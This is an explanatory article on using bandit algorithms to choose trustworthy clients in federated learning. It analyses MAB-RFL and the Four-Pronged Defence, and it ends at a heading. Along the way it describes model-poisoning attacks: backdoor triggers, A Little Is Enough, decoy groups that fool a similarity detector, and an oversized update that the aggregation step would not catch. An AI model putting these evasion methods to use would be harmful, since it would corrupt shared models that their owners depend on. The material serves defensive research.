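# Bandit methods for choosing which clients to trust in federated learning under attack

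## Why choosing clients to trust is a bandit problem

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each participant, called a client, may be a phone, a hospital or a company. It trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the updated model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. Nobody else sees a client's data, which protects privacy but also prevents anyone from checking whether an update came from honest training.

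Bandit methods are one response to that problem. The server keeps a record of how each client has behaved, favours clients with good records and continues to test the rest. The mathematics comes from a puzzle about slot machines with unknown odds, and some of its assumptions fail when clients try to cheat.

### One round of training

In FedAvg, the scheme of McMahan and colleagues, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients. Each one runs some passes of gradient descent over its own data, adjusting the parameters to reduce the model's errors, and returns the updated model. The server then averages the returned models, giving more weight to clients with more data. Combining several clients' models into one is called aggregation.

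Suppose a model has a single parameter, now at 1.0, and five clients train it on equal amounts of data. A returns 1.8, B 2.0, C 2.1, D 2.5 and E 2.1. The server averages these values to get 2.1, and the next round starts from that average. A real network has hundreds of thousands of parameters or far more, and the server averages each of them in the same way.

Honest clients send different updates because their data differ. One person's typing, for example, is a poor sample of everyone's typing. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). This makes defence harder, because an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

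Decentralised federated learning does without the server. Each client exchanges models with its neighbours, the clients to which it has a direct link, and combines what it receives by itself. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, write the step for client i as

θᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ θⱼ(t) + Δθᵢ(t)

where the sum runs over i and its neighbours, the weights wᵢⱼ add up to one, and Δθᵢ is the change from i's own training. If A has links only to B and E and weights all three models equally, it mixes 1.8, 2.0 and 2.1 into 1.97 and then adds its own training step. There is no central machine to fail or to trust. On the other hand, A has just two models to compare with its own, where the server had five.

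### What malicious clients can do

A malicious client, also called Byzantine, may send anything. The term comes from distributed computing, where it describes a component that can fail in any way. Suppose E wants the shared parameter to be −5. The other four values sum to 8.4, so E sends −33.4 and the average is exactly −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved the general case in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. If the server uses any fixed weighted sum of the updates, one malicious client that knows the others' updates can make the result any value it chooses. In the network without a server, the same −33.4 pulls A's mixture to about −9.9, and A passes the error on to its other neighbours in the next round.

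This is an untargeted attack, which aims to make the model bad at everything. A value of −33.4 is easy to spot among values near 2, so practical attacks are harder to detect. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) describes one called A Little Is Enough, in which the attackers measure the spread of honest updates and shift their own by an amount that stays within it. In another, each attacker sends the average honest update with its sign reversed and its size multiplied by ε. With 20 clients, five of them malicious, the plain average still points in the right direction while ε is below 3.

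In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead wants a model that works normally except when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular pattern of pixels, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who relabels 30 km/h signs as 80 km/h in street-sign data. An attacker can poison the training data this way and train as usual, or alter the model directly, for instance by scaling up the update so that it survives averaging. The usual measure of success is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

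Researchers disagree about which aim is worse. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, regard untargeted attacks as the more severe threat because they can cripple a model completely. Nguyen and colleagues call backdoors the harder problem, since a server can catch a plainly bad model by testing its accuracy, but a backdoored model passes that test. The second point matters more for a method that scores clients, because a backdoor attacker can train a model to get a good score. Pan and Tang write the objective this attacker minimises as a sum of three terms: the error on ordinary inputs, the error on triggered inputs (measured against the attacker's answer), and a penalty for whatever statistic the defender is known to check.

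### Robust aggregation and its short memory

The standard defences replace the average with something harder to drag. Five of them recur as baselines in work on bandit selection.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps only the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f the number assumed malicious. The trimmed mean takes each parameter separately, drops the few largest and smallest values and averages the rest. The median takes the middle value of each parameter. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses both the trimmed mean and the median. FLAME clusters the updates by direction and discards the outliers, scales down any that are too large, and adds random noise to remove what remains of a backdoor. DnC (divide-and-conquer), which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed, finds the direction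 in which the updates vary most and removes a fixed share of the updates, those farthest along it.

With E sending −33.4, Krum and the median both return 2.0 and the trimmed mean returns 1.97, all close to the four honest clients' average of 2.1. In harder cases, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* reports large increases in error for four methods whose designers had claimed robustness. On a standard image task, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr cut accuracy by 45.6% without seeing any honest client's update, compared with 11.8% and 30.0% for the two best earlier attacks. In their tests of defences on the same task, DnC reduced the worst accuracy loss from 36.8% to 6.1%, though its guarantee holds only for IID data.

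Li and colleagues tested eight aggregation rules, including Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, against five types of attack. None worked in every case. All performed much worse on non-IID data, and some failed there even without an attacker, presumably because they discarded honest clients that differed from the rest. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a newer rule that strongly limits the bias an attacker can introduce and runs fast enough for large networks.

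These rules have two limitations. Li and colleagues note that every rule they tested treats each round separately, so a client that sent −33.4 in round 10 is not treated any differently in round 11. The rules also need most of the updates the server receives to come from honest clients, and random selection does not ensure that. If three of ten clients are malicious and the server draws three at random, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in 22 of the 120 possible draws, or 18% of rounds. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by having every client take part in every round. A server with thousands of clients cannot do that, so it has to select some of them, and it may as well use what it has seen in earlier rounds to do so.

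### The bandit problem and UCB1

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options and sees a reward only for the option chosen. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or arms. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) assumes that each arm i pays random rewards with a fixed mean μᵢ that the gambler does not know. To earn a high total, the gambler has to balance exploitation, playing the arm with the best average so far, against exploration, playing other arms in case their averages are misleading.

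Regret measures the cost of not knowing. If μ* is the best arm's mean and Tⱼ(n) the number of times the gambler has played arm j after n plays, then

regret = n μ* − Σⱼ μⱼ E[Tⱼ(n)]

which is what constant play of the best arm would have earned, on average, minus what the gambler earned. Exploring at random in a constant share of rounds makes regret grow in proportion to n, because the waste never stops. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that no strategy can do better in the long run than growth in proportion to ln n.

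UCB1, the rule that Auer and colleagues analysed, attains that rate. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, states it in two lines: play each arm once, then at every time t play the arm with the largest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / N)

where N counts how often the gambler has played that arm. This index is an upper confidence bound (UCB), and the square root is the exploration bonus.

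The form of the bonus comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality. For N rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of the true mean by a or more is at most e^(−2Na²). Setting a equal to the bonus turns the exponent into −4 ln t and the limit into t⁻⁴, which is one in 10,000 at round 10. The true mean therefore almost always lies below the index. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same form from normally distributed rewards, whose average has an error that shrinks like 1/√N. The ln t also makes the bonus of a neglected arm grow slowly, so the algorithm never drops an arm for good.

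The gambler then plays a worse arm only if at least one of three things is true: the best arm's average is far too low, the worse arm's average is far too high, or the worse arm's bonus still exceeds half the gap Δ between the two means. The first two are rare. The third stops once the gambler has played the worse arm about 8 ln n / Δ² times, which gives the logarithmic bound. The bound is loose for short runs. With a gap of 0.5 and 25 rounds of training, the formula gives 103 plays, about four times the number of rounds, so it doesn't limit how often the gambler plays the worse arm.

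Many systems write the bonus as c√(ln t / N) and treat c, the exploration constant, as a setting. UCB1 has c = √2.

To see how the rule works, suppose the server chooses one client per round from A, B and a malicious E, and scores each update from 0 to 1 for how honest it looks. In the first three rounds it tries each client once, and A scores 0.8, B 0.6 and E 0.3.

| Round t | Index of A | Index of B | Index of E | Choice | Score |
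|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 + 1.67 = 2.47 | 0.60 + 1.67 = 2.27 | 0.30 + 1.67 = 1.97 | A | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.75 + 1.27 = 2.02 | 0.60 + 1.79 = 2.39 | 0.30 + 1.79 = 2.09 | B | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.75 + 1.34 = 2.09 | 0.60 + 1.34 = 1.94 | 0.30 + 1.89 = 2.19 | E | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.75 + 1.39 = 2.14 | 0.60 + 1.39 = 1.99 | 0.25 + 1.39 = 1.64 | A | |

In round 6 the server selects E, the client with by far the worst record, because it has tried E once and the others twice. If every client keeps scoring its average, the server next selects E in round 12. A gambler would lose little by this, just one poor payout each time. But a server that merges the update from every client it selects will have let E's into the shared model three times in twelve rounds, and a backdoor can persist beyond the round in which it was planted. Regret does not measure that lasting harm. One way to avoid it is to audit, which means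 testing a client's model before deciding whether to aggregate it. The server can then explore without necessarily merging a poisoned model.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, the other common rule, has no bonus. It represents its belief about each arm's mean as a probability distribution, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the arm with the highest draw. For rewards of 0 or 1, the Beta distribution is a convenient choice. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts every arm at Beta(1, 1), which is uniform between 0 and 1. Each success then adds 1 to the first parameter, and each failure adds 1 to the second. The mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as the counts grow. The version in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also handles fractional scores. For a score of 0.7, it records a success with probability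 0.7 and a failure otherwise.

Suppose client A has eight successes and two failures, so the belief about it is Beta(9, 3), with mean 0.75. A newcomer at Beta(1, 1) has exactly a one in four chance of beating it in a draw. If the newcomer then collects two successes and eight failures, that chance falls to about one in 220. Exploration declines as evidence comes in, without anyone having to choose a constant. It also favors arms that might still prove to be the best. In an example with three arms, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives choice probabilities of roughly 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Further testing would be very unlikely to show that the arm with probability 0 is the best.

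### Clients as arms

In bandit terms, the server is the gambler, each client is an arm, and a round of training is a play. In a decentralised network, each client is a gambler and its neighbours are the arms, as in Pan and Tang's defence. The reward is the score that the server, or the auditing neighbour, gives an update after examining it. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) cites a method that scores each client's model on test data held by the server, and that kept its accuracy when 10 of 50 clients were malicious. A client's trust score is a running summary of its rewards.

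The bandit analogy holds only when observations are limited, either because the server receives updates only from the clients it selects or because a client can audit only some of its neighbours. A server that could examine every client's update in every round would have nothing to explore, and a bandit would add nothing to plain scoring.

Researchers first used bandits in federated learning to save time and communication. Xia's *Multi-Armed Bandit Based Client Scheduling for Federated Learning* (2020) used a UCB rule to find fast clients when the server does not know the state of their wireless links. In *Client Selection for Generalization in Accelerated Federated Learning* (2023; journal version 2025), Ben Ami, Cohen and Zhao noted that earlier bandit schedulers settle on the quickest clients and overfit to those clients' data. Their reward therefore combines speed with a term that is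 positive for clients the server has used too little and negative for those it has used too much. In simulations that chose 25 of 500 clients per round, the model reached a given accuracy sooner than under random selection or the older UCB scheduler. *Adaptive Client Sampling in Federated Learning via Online Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different bandit algorithm to speed up convergence.

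A system labelled "UCB" may not follow the UCB rule. *Election of Collaborators via Reinforcement Learning for Federated Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Khan, Kontio and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula, but its algorithm ranks collaborators by how far their scores lie from the average. It selects the closest fifth in even rounds and the farthest fifth in odd rounds, and does not use the number of times each collaborator has taken part. Bandit methods were used to schedule clients before they were used for defence, beginning with MAB-RFL, which runs Thompson sampling on a central server.

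### Where the analogy breaks

Speed and honesty make very different rewards, and even for speed the textbook assumptions do not quite hold.

A server chooses many clients at once. Choosing 25 from 500 offers about 2¹³⁹ possible groups, far too many to treat each group as an arm. A simpler method is to compute one index per client and take the highest 25. That works if each client's contribution doesn't depend on the others', but often it does. In the setting of Ben Ami and colleagues, the slowest client fixes the length of the round, so adding a fast client to a slow group gains nothing. *MAB-based Client Selection for Federated Learning with Uncertain Resources in Mobile Networks* (2020) addressed the same problem by splitting the reward into upload and training times that each belong to a single client. Trust is harder to split this way because the effect of an update depends on the rest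 of the group. A slightly poisoned update may do no harm among twenty honest ones but determine the result among three, and under a rule like Krum, a client's score depends on who else is in the group.

Clients also change over time, whereas the theorem for UCB1 assumes that each client's mean reward is fixed. Even honest clients violate this assumption because their losses fall as the shared model improves. *Bandit-based Communication-Efficient Client Selection Strategies for Federated Learning* (2020) handles this drift by giving older observations less weight. A malicious client can change on purpose. If it behaves well for 50 rounds, scoring 0.9 each time, and then attacks, scoring 0.1 each time, its plain average takes 30 attacking rounds to fall to 0.6, the level of a mediocre honest client. Some bandit methods don't require fixed reward distributions. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*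 (Slivkins, 2019) assumes fixed distributions in its first four chapters and covers adversarial rewards in the next three, while *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, makes no statistical assumptions about the payoffs. But methods for adversarial rewards still maximise the reward they receive, and in a defence that reward may be false.

This seems to me the deepest of the mismatches.

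A gambler can count the coins a slot machine pays out, and a server can measure its clients' speed almost as reliably, but it can only estimate their honesty from material they chose to send. Németh and colleagues point out that malicious clients can make themselves attractive for selection. They give the example of a server that prefers small updates, where an attacker can keep its update small by training its backdoor at a very low learning rate. More observations do not help, because the confidence bound covers only sampling error and shrinks as N grows. If a backdoored update scores 0.9 every time, the interval narrows around 0.9 and the server becomes more confident in a wrong estimate. There are also proofs that an attacker who can falsify rewards can steer a UCB learner to an arm of the attacker's choice.

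Finally, malicious clients can work together to manipulate scores that compare clients with one another. Statistical dependence between arms is not a problem by itself. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer remark that their bound for UCB1 still holds under dependence, provided that each arm's expected reward stays the same whatever its past rewards were. Blanchard and colleagues show how collusion can defeat a rule that selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose the honest clients send 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5 as before, and two attackers join them. One sends −58.4, which drags the average of all six updates to −10. The other sends −10, which now has the smallest total squared distance, so the rule selects it. To block this attack, Krum counts only the distances to the nearest updates. A server that used the simpler measure as a reward, and kept a separate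 trust score for each client, would lower the first attacker's score and raise the second's.

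## MAB-RFL: Thompson sampling at a central server

Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning*, introduced MAB-RFL (multi-armed-bandit-based robust federated learning), an early system that extended the use of bandits from scheduling clients to defending against attacks. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that an older defence, AFA, already used a client's record to decide whether it could take part. AFA permanently blocks a client that has sent enough bad updates, whereas MAB-RFL lowers the client's chance of selection but never to zero.

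### Why selection might matter

A server that picks clients at random keeps selecting ones it has already identified as malicious. To measure the effect, Wan and colleagues simulated 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, with 10 chosen in each round. In the first version, the server draws 10 clients at random and averages all their updates. In the second, it draws 10 at random but discards every malicious update before averaging. In the third, it draws all 10 from the honest clients. The third version's model ended about 5 points more accurate than the second's and converged faster.

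The 5-point difference between those two servers comes from the extra honest updates, since neither server ever merges a malicious one. On average, 3 of 10 randomly drawn clients are malicious, so the discarding server merges an average of 7 honest updates, while the other merges 10. Drawing 14 clients would raise the discarding server's average to 9.8 but require more communication. The 5 points are close to the upper limit for this setting, because the simulated server knows exactly which clients are malicious, while a real one has to find out.

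### How the server selects clients

For each client k, the server keeps two counts, both starting at 1. B_k counts the updates it has judged benign, and M_k counts those it has judged malicious. Each round runs as follows.

1. For each client, the server draws a number p_k from Beta(B_k, M_k) and includes the client with probability p_k. If this leaves nobody, it picks a random group.
2. It sends the current model to the selected clients and collects their updates.
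3. Two detectors examine the updates and flag the suspicious ones.
4. The server adds 1 to M_k for each flagged client and 1 to B_k for each other selected client. The counts of clients it did not select stay as they were.
5. It aggregates the updates that neither detector flagged.

Ordinary Thompson sampling plays only the arm with the highest draw. Wan and colleagues instead include or exclude each client independently of the others, so the number selected varies. With 50 clients, the first round includes about 25. They reject the obvious extension, taking the m highest draws, where m is the number of honest clients, because the server does not know m and clients come and go.

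This change removes more of Thompson sampling than it seems to. The chance that the server includes client k is the average value of p_k, which for a Beta distribution is

P(include k) = B_k / (B_k + M_k)

The width of a client's Beta distribution does not affect its chance of selection. A newcomer at Beta(1, 1) and a client with a long mixed record at Beta(50, 50) each take part in half of the rounds. Wan and colleagues attribute exploration to the wide distribution of a rarely selected client, which may produce a large p_k, but it can just as well produce a small one, and the two possibilities cancel out. Width matters in ordinary Thompson sampling because the option with the highest draw is selected, and a wide distribution sometimes produces that draw. MAB-RFL does not compare clients' draws, so the server could skip the Beta draw and select each client with probability B_k/(B_k + M_k)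 without changing how often it is selected.

MAB-RFL still explores because of its starting counts. A client that the detectors have caught all n times it was selected still has a 1/(n + 2) chance of being selected in each round, so the server waits n + 2 rounds on average before selecting it again. The number of selections grows roughly as √(2T) over T rounds, which comes to about 13 in 100 rounds and 140 in 10,000. In the long run, this is far more retesting than under UCB1, where the number grows logarithmically. A caught client wastes a transmission but does no damage to the model, because the detectors examine its update before the server merges it.

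### Flagging updates that are too similar

The first detector looks for sybil attacks, in which one attacker controls many clients and has them all send identical or nearly identical updates. These attacks are hard for Krum to defend against because identical malicious updates are each other's closest neighbours.

The detector relies on honest updates pointing in different directions. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale from 1 for two updates in the same direction, through 0 for two at right angles, to −1 for opposites. In a test with IID data and equally large datasets, Wan and colleagues found that even the most similar pair of honest updates fell to a cosine similarity near 0 after several rounds. They attribute this to honest gradients shrinking towards zero as the model converges. Two clients whose updates still point in nearly the same direction late in training are therefore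 suspicious.

The server draws a graph with one point for each selected client, and links clients j and k in round t if

cos(g_j, g_k) ≥ max(c_max · e^((1−t)/20), c_min)

where g_j and g_k are their updates. It then flags every client in the largest connected group. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the threshold starts at 0.3 and reaches its floor of 0.1 in round 23. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it falls from 0.7 to 0.3 by round 18. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so for most of a CIFAR-10 run the server links two updates that are almost perpendicular. One link is enough to join a group. If A resembles B and B resembles C, the detector flags all three, however different A and C are.

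The first detector removes only one group per round, so an attacker who knows the rule can supply a decoy. Wan and colleagues tested an attack in which half of the malicious clients send the poisoned update and the other half copy one honest client's update. Suppose there are 24 malicious clients and the server has selected everyone. The 12 copies and the honest original form a group of 13, while the poisoned updates form a group of 12. The detector flags the group of 13, including the innocent client, and the poisoned updates pass to the second detector. If each client kept its role, the decoys would collect bad marks and take part less often, and the poisoned group would then tend to become the largest. An attacker could avoid that by rotating the roles.

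### Flagging outliers

The second detector handles malicious updates that differ from one another. Honest updates on non-IID data also differ, so the server first smooths each client's updates over time. It computes a momentum vector

m_k(t) = g_k(t) + λ^(t − t_k) · m_k(t_k)

where t_k is the last round in which the server selected client k. The exponent discounts old information: with λ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, a vector from the previous round counts for a tenth and one from two rounds back for a hundredth. That is very little smoothing. If a client takes part in every round and the noise in its updates is independent from round to round, this momentum reduces the noise relative to the signal by only about 10%.

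The server scales every momentum vector to length 1. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the vectors vary most and describes each vector by its position along them. Agglomerative clustering starts with every client in its own group and keeps merging the closest groups until two are left. If the cosine similarity between the two groups' average directions exceeds a threshold α, the server keeps every client. Otherwise it flags the smaller group. The threshold is 0 on CIFAR-10 and −0.1 on MNIST, so the server flags a group only when the average directions are at least 90 degrees apart. Without the threshold, it would discard a group of honest clients whenever there was no attack.

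Flagging the smaller group assumes that most of the remaining clients are honest, which is far from certain when 24 of the 50 clients are malicious. In the first round, when each client has a 1/2 chance of being selected, the selected malicious clients outnumber the selected honest ones 34% of the time. The first detector may already have removed many of the malicious clients. If it hasn't, and the malicious and honest clients' updates point in different directions, the second detector flags the honest clients. Their chance of selection then drops from 1/2 to 1/3 while that of the malicious clients rises to 2/3, which makes the same mistake more likely in the next round.

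To aggregate, the server averages the surviving momentum vectors, all scaled to length 1, and multiplies the result by the average length of the surviving updates before scaling. Unlike in FedAvg, every survivor counts equally toward the direction, and the server doesn't need to know dataset sizes. Wan and colleagues argue that this limits the damage from any single malicious update that escapes detection, but it limits only the effect on direction. Neither detector checks the lengths used to set the step size. If 19 survivors send updates of length 1 and a twentieth sends an honest update multiplied by 1,000, the average length is about 51, and the model takes a step 51 times too long. Capping the lengths or using their median instead of their average would prevent this. None of the attacks in the experiments exploits this weakness.

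### What the bandit can learn

The reward in MAB-RFL is 1 if neither detector flags the update and 0 otherwise. The server updates its counts from this reward alone and never tests whether a client's update improved the model. *Shielding Federated Learning* treats this partly as an advantage, since a client with bad data is also worth avoiding, but an honest client with unusual data can build up the same record as an attacker.

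Suppose the two detectors pass a constant fraction q of a client's updates. If the server examined every client in every round, it would merge this client's update in a fraction q of rounds. With the bandit, the client's record settles at q, so the server selects the client in a fraction q of rounds. It merges the client's update in a fraction q² of rounds, because the client must be selected and then pass.

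| Updates that the detectors pass | Rounds merged without the bandit | Rounds merged with the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are long-run figures, which a run of 100 rounds only approaches. The bandit helps greatly when the detectors catch an attacker most of the time, but very little when they usually miss the attacker. An attacker whose updates always pass is eventually selected in nearly every round. By the same arithmetic, an honest client that the detectors wrongly flag 10% of the time contributes in 81% of rounds.

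The bandit can also help indirectly, by changing the mix of updates that the detectors compare. If there are 24 malicious clients that the detectors always catch and 26 honest ones that they always pass, the server selects about 12 malicious and 13 honest clients per round at first, and about 2 and 25 by round 50. Detection then becomes easier, because both detectors judge clients against one another and the second needs an honest majority. But this only happens if the detectors were right in the early rounds, when the share of malicious clients was highest.

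*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) formulates defence as a partially observable decision problem, in which honesty is a hidden state that the server must infer from indirect signals. This formulation fits MAB-RFL better than the standard bandit does. Passing the detectors is only evidence of honesty, but MAB-RFL counts every pass as a full success and cannot record whether an update passed easily or barely.

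It also gives a pass from round 1 the same weight as one from round 99, which makes it vulnerable to clients that earn trust before they attack.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Wan and colleagues ran 50 clients for 100 rounds on each dataset, with 0 to 48% of the clients malicious. The data were non-IID. Each client had one dominant class that supplied about half of its examples, and the other nine classes supplied the rest. They compared MAB-RFL with Krum, the median, DnC, FABA, which repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average, and centered clipping, which shrinks updates that are too long.

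The three attacks differ in how much the attackers know. In label flipping, they know nothing about the other clients or the defence. They reverse the order of the class labels in their own data, so that with ten classes a 3 becomes a 6, and train as usual. In A Little Is Enough, they use knowledge of the honest updates to shift each parameter by z standard deviations, where z grows with the number of attackers. With 50 clients, z is 0.08 when 5 are malicious and 1.43 when 24 are. In the third attack, from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, they also use knowledge of the defence to search for the poisoned update that moves the aggregated result farthest from the honest average.

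The table gives the final accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for MAB-RFL and for DnC, its closest rival.

| Attack | MAB-RFL, 30% malicious | DnC, 30% malicious | MAB-RFL, 48% malicious | DnC, 48% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 75.61 | 67.16 | 73.78 | 67.45 |
| A Little Is Enough | 74.84 | 74.14 | 73.68 | 40.59 |
| Tailored to the defence | 70.35 | 70.28 | 67.90 | 60.35 |

MAB-RFL beat DnC in all 18 combinations of attack and attacker share on CIFAR-10, but with 30% malicious clients the two were nearly level on two of the three attacks. The largest gap was 33 points, under A Little Is Enough at the highest attacker share tested. With 44% malicious clients, the gap under that attack was only 3.2 points. The other four defences did much worse when attackers were numerous. Once 40% of clients were malicious, Krum, the median and FABA all fell to 10% accuracy under both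 of the stronger attacks, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

Without an attack, MAB-RFL was less accurate than plain averaging, with 76.33% against 77.02% on CIFAR-10 and 97.82% against 98.01% on MNIST. MNIST is an easy dataset and separates the better methods less clearly. DnC slightly outperformed MAB-RFL there in four cases, all with at most 30% malicious clients. With 48% malicious clients, MAB-RFL stayed above 95% under every attack, while DnC dropped to 77.91% under label flipping.

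Leads of a point or less in these results mean little. MAB-RFL scored 77.27% on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients flipping labels, better than it did with no attackers and better than plain averaging. DnC's accuracy under label flipping rose by 11 points as the share of malicious clients grew from 40% to 48%. Neither result makes sense as an effect of the attack, so accuracy probably varies by chance between runs by at least a point for MAB-RFL and by much more for DnC. The gaps under the A Little Is Enough attack with 48% malicious clients are too large to dismiss as chance.

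In Wan and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-10, the tailored attack reduced MAB-RFL's accuracy from 76.33% to 67.90%, although they write that the attacks had no impact. The decoy group was the attack's only adaptation to MAB-RFL, and the search for the poisoned update used Krum as the known defence. An attacker who optimised against the clustering step, or who used knowledge of the selection counts, might do more damage.

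All three attacks are untargeted and accuracy is the only measure, so the experiments don't show how MAB-RFL would handle backdoors. The first detector links accomplices, so it would miss a single client sending a backdoored update. The second flags that client only if its group's direction is at least 90 degrees away from the rest. A lone backdoor attacker who stays close to the direction of the honest updates would pass both checks and gain trust each time.

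### How much of the result belongs to the bandit

MAB-RFL differs from the methods it is compared with in client selection, both detectors, momentum and aggregation. *Shielding Federated Learning* contains no experiment that keeps the detectors but replaces adaptive selection with random selection or with all 50 clients, so its accuracy figures can't be credited to the bandit. The motivating test does isolate selection, but it assumes perfect knowledge of which clients are malicious and uses no bandit.

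Most of MAB-RFL's robustness may come from its detectors rather than from the bandit. Its largest lead is against A Little Is Enough, an attack in which all attackers send an identical update, which the first detector is designed to catch. The experiments also have only 50 clients and no limit on how many the server selects, so it could examine every update in every round. The bandit can still save communication, reduce the number of malicious clients selected, and give the server a second chance to exclude those that sometimes evade the detectors.

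The closest substitute for the missing experiment comes from the follow-up system, which selects clients with a modified version of the Beta rule. Wan, Lu and colleagues removed this selection step, kept the other parts and ran four attacks on CIFAR-10 with 30% malicious clients. Accuracy fell by between 0.57 and 3.37 points, depending on the attack. Removing one of the detectors instead lowered accuracy by as much as 10.5 points. If the bandit in MAB-RFL contributes about as much as this selection step, it would account for a modest part of the lead over DnC at high attacker shares, but this estimate is rough because the two systems use different detectors.

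Evidence from later comparisons is thin. Wan, Lu and colleagues criticise MAB-RFL by name but did not include it among the five defences they tested against their new system. An indirect comparison is possible because their experiments also use CIFAR-10, 50 clients, the same model structure and the same degree of non-IID data. Under A Little Is Enough with 48% malicious clients, MAB-RFL finished 3.3 points below plain averaging without an attack, and the newer system finished 3.9 points below. With 30% malicious clients, the gaps were 2.2 and 2.1 points. The newer system therefore shows no clear improvement on this attack. The comparison is loose, because clients had somewhat less data in the later experiments and some of the defences tested in both sets scored very differently. With 30% of clients running A Little Is Enough, FABA reached 59.83% in the earlier experiments and 36.50% in the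 later ones, while the median scored 52.91% and 50.47%, so their ranking reversed. A lead over DnC in one set of runs is therefore weak evidence of a lead elsewhere.

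## The Four-Pronged Defence: clients that earn trust before attacking

MAB-RFL selects clients based on their whole record, so good behaviour early in training protects a client that turns malicious later. Wan and colleagues raise this objection in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*.

Suppose the detectors pass a client's first 30 updates and flag its next 10. Both of its counts started at 1, so the belief about it is now Beta(31, 11), and the server still selects it in 31/42 of rounds, or 74%. The detectors would have to flag 30 updates in all to bring that rate to 50%.

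A selected update still has to pass the detectors, so the objection matters only if the detectors catch some poisoned updates and miss others. If they miss one of the ten poisoned updates, the client is at Beta(32, 10), and the server selects it in 76% of rounds. At the same miss rate, the server merges a poisoned update from this client in about 7.6% of rounds.

### The worse of two records

The Four-Pronged Defence keeps two records for each client, one covering all its selections and one covering the last ten. With B for updates judged benign and M for those judged malicious, the server includes client k with a probability drawn from

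Beta(1 + B_all, 1 + M_all) if B_all/(B_all + M_all) < B_recent/(B_recent + M_recent)

Beta(1 + B_recent, 1 + M_recent) otherwise

The server therefore uses whichever record shows the smaller share of benign updates, so a client needs a good record both recently and overall to be selected often. In the example, the overall share is 30/40 and the recent share is 0/10, so the server draws from Beta(1, 11) and selects the client in 1/12 of rounds, or about 8%.

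The table follows the same client from the moment it turns, assuming that the detectors flag every poisoned update.

| Flagged updates since turning | Chance of selection, lifetime record | Chance of selection, worse of two records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 92% |
| 1 | 94% | 83% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% |
| 10 | 74% | 8% |
| 40 | 43% | 8% |

With a lifetime record alone, the chance would reach 8% only after 340 flagged updates, or about 2,200 rounds. If the detectors miss 10% of the poisoned updates, then under the new rule the server selects the client in only about 13% of rounds in the long run, and merges a poisoned update from it in about 1.3% of all rounds.

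The window counts selections rather than rounds, so it updates slowly for a client that the server rarely selects. Suppose the client in the example was honest all along and the ten flags were mistakes. It needs eight clean updates to return to 78%, which takes about 33 rounds. An attacker trying to regain trust has to wait just as long.

Among clients with very poor records, the formula can give the worse client a higher chance of selection, because it compares shares rather than the resulting probabilities and uses the recent record when the shares tie. A client that the detectors have flagged 40 times out of 40 has a share of zero on both records, so its chance of selection stays at 1/12, or 8.3%. If one of its last ten updates had passed, its overall share would be the lower of the two, and Beta(2, 40) would give it only 4.8%. MAB-RFL would have reduced the client with 40 flags to 2.4%.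 Taking the smaller of the two probabilities would fix this problem.

Early in training the records are nearly empty, so the server would be choosing almost at random, which slows convergence. Wan and colleagues therefore let every client take part in the first ten rounds. If most clients are honest, this also guarantees that honest updates outnumber malicious ones in those rounds, whereas MAB-RFL's random first draw can produce a malicious majority. But a malicious client that behaves well for those ten rounds fills its window with clean updates and has a 92% chance of being selected in round 11.

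### What the experiments measure

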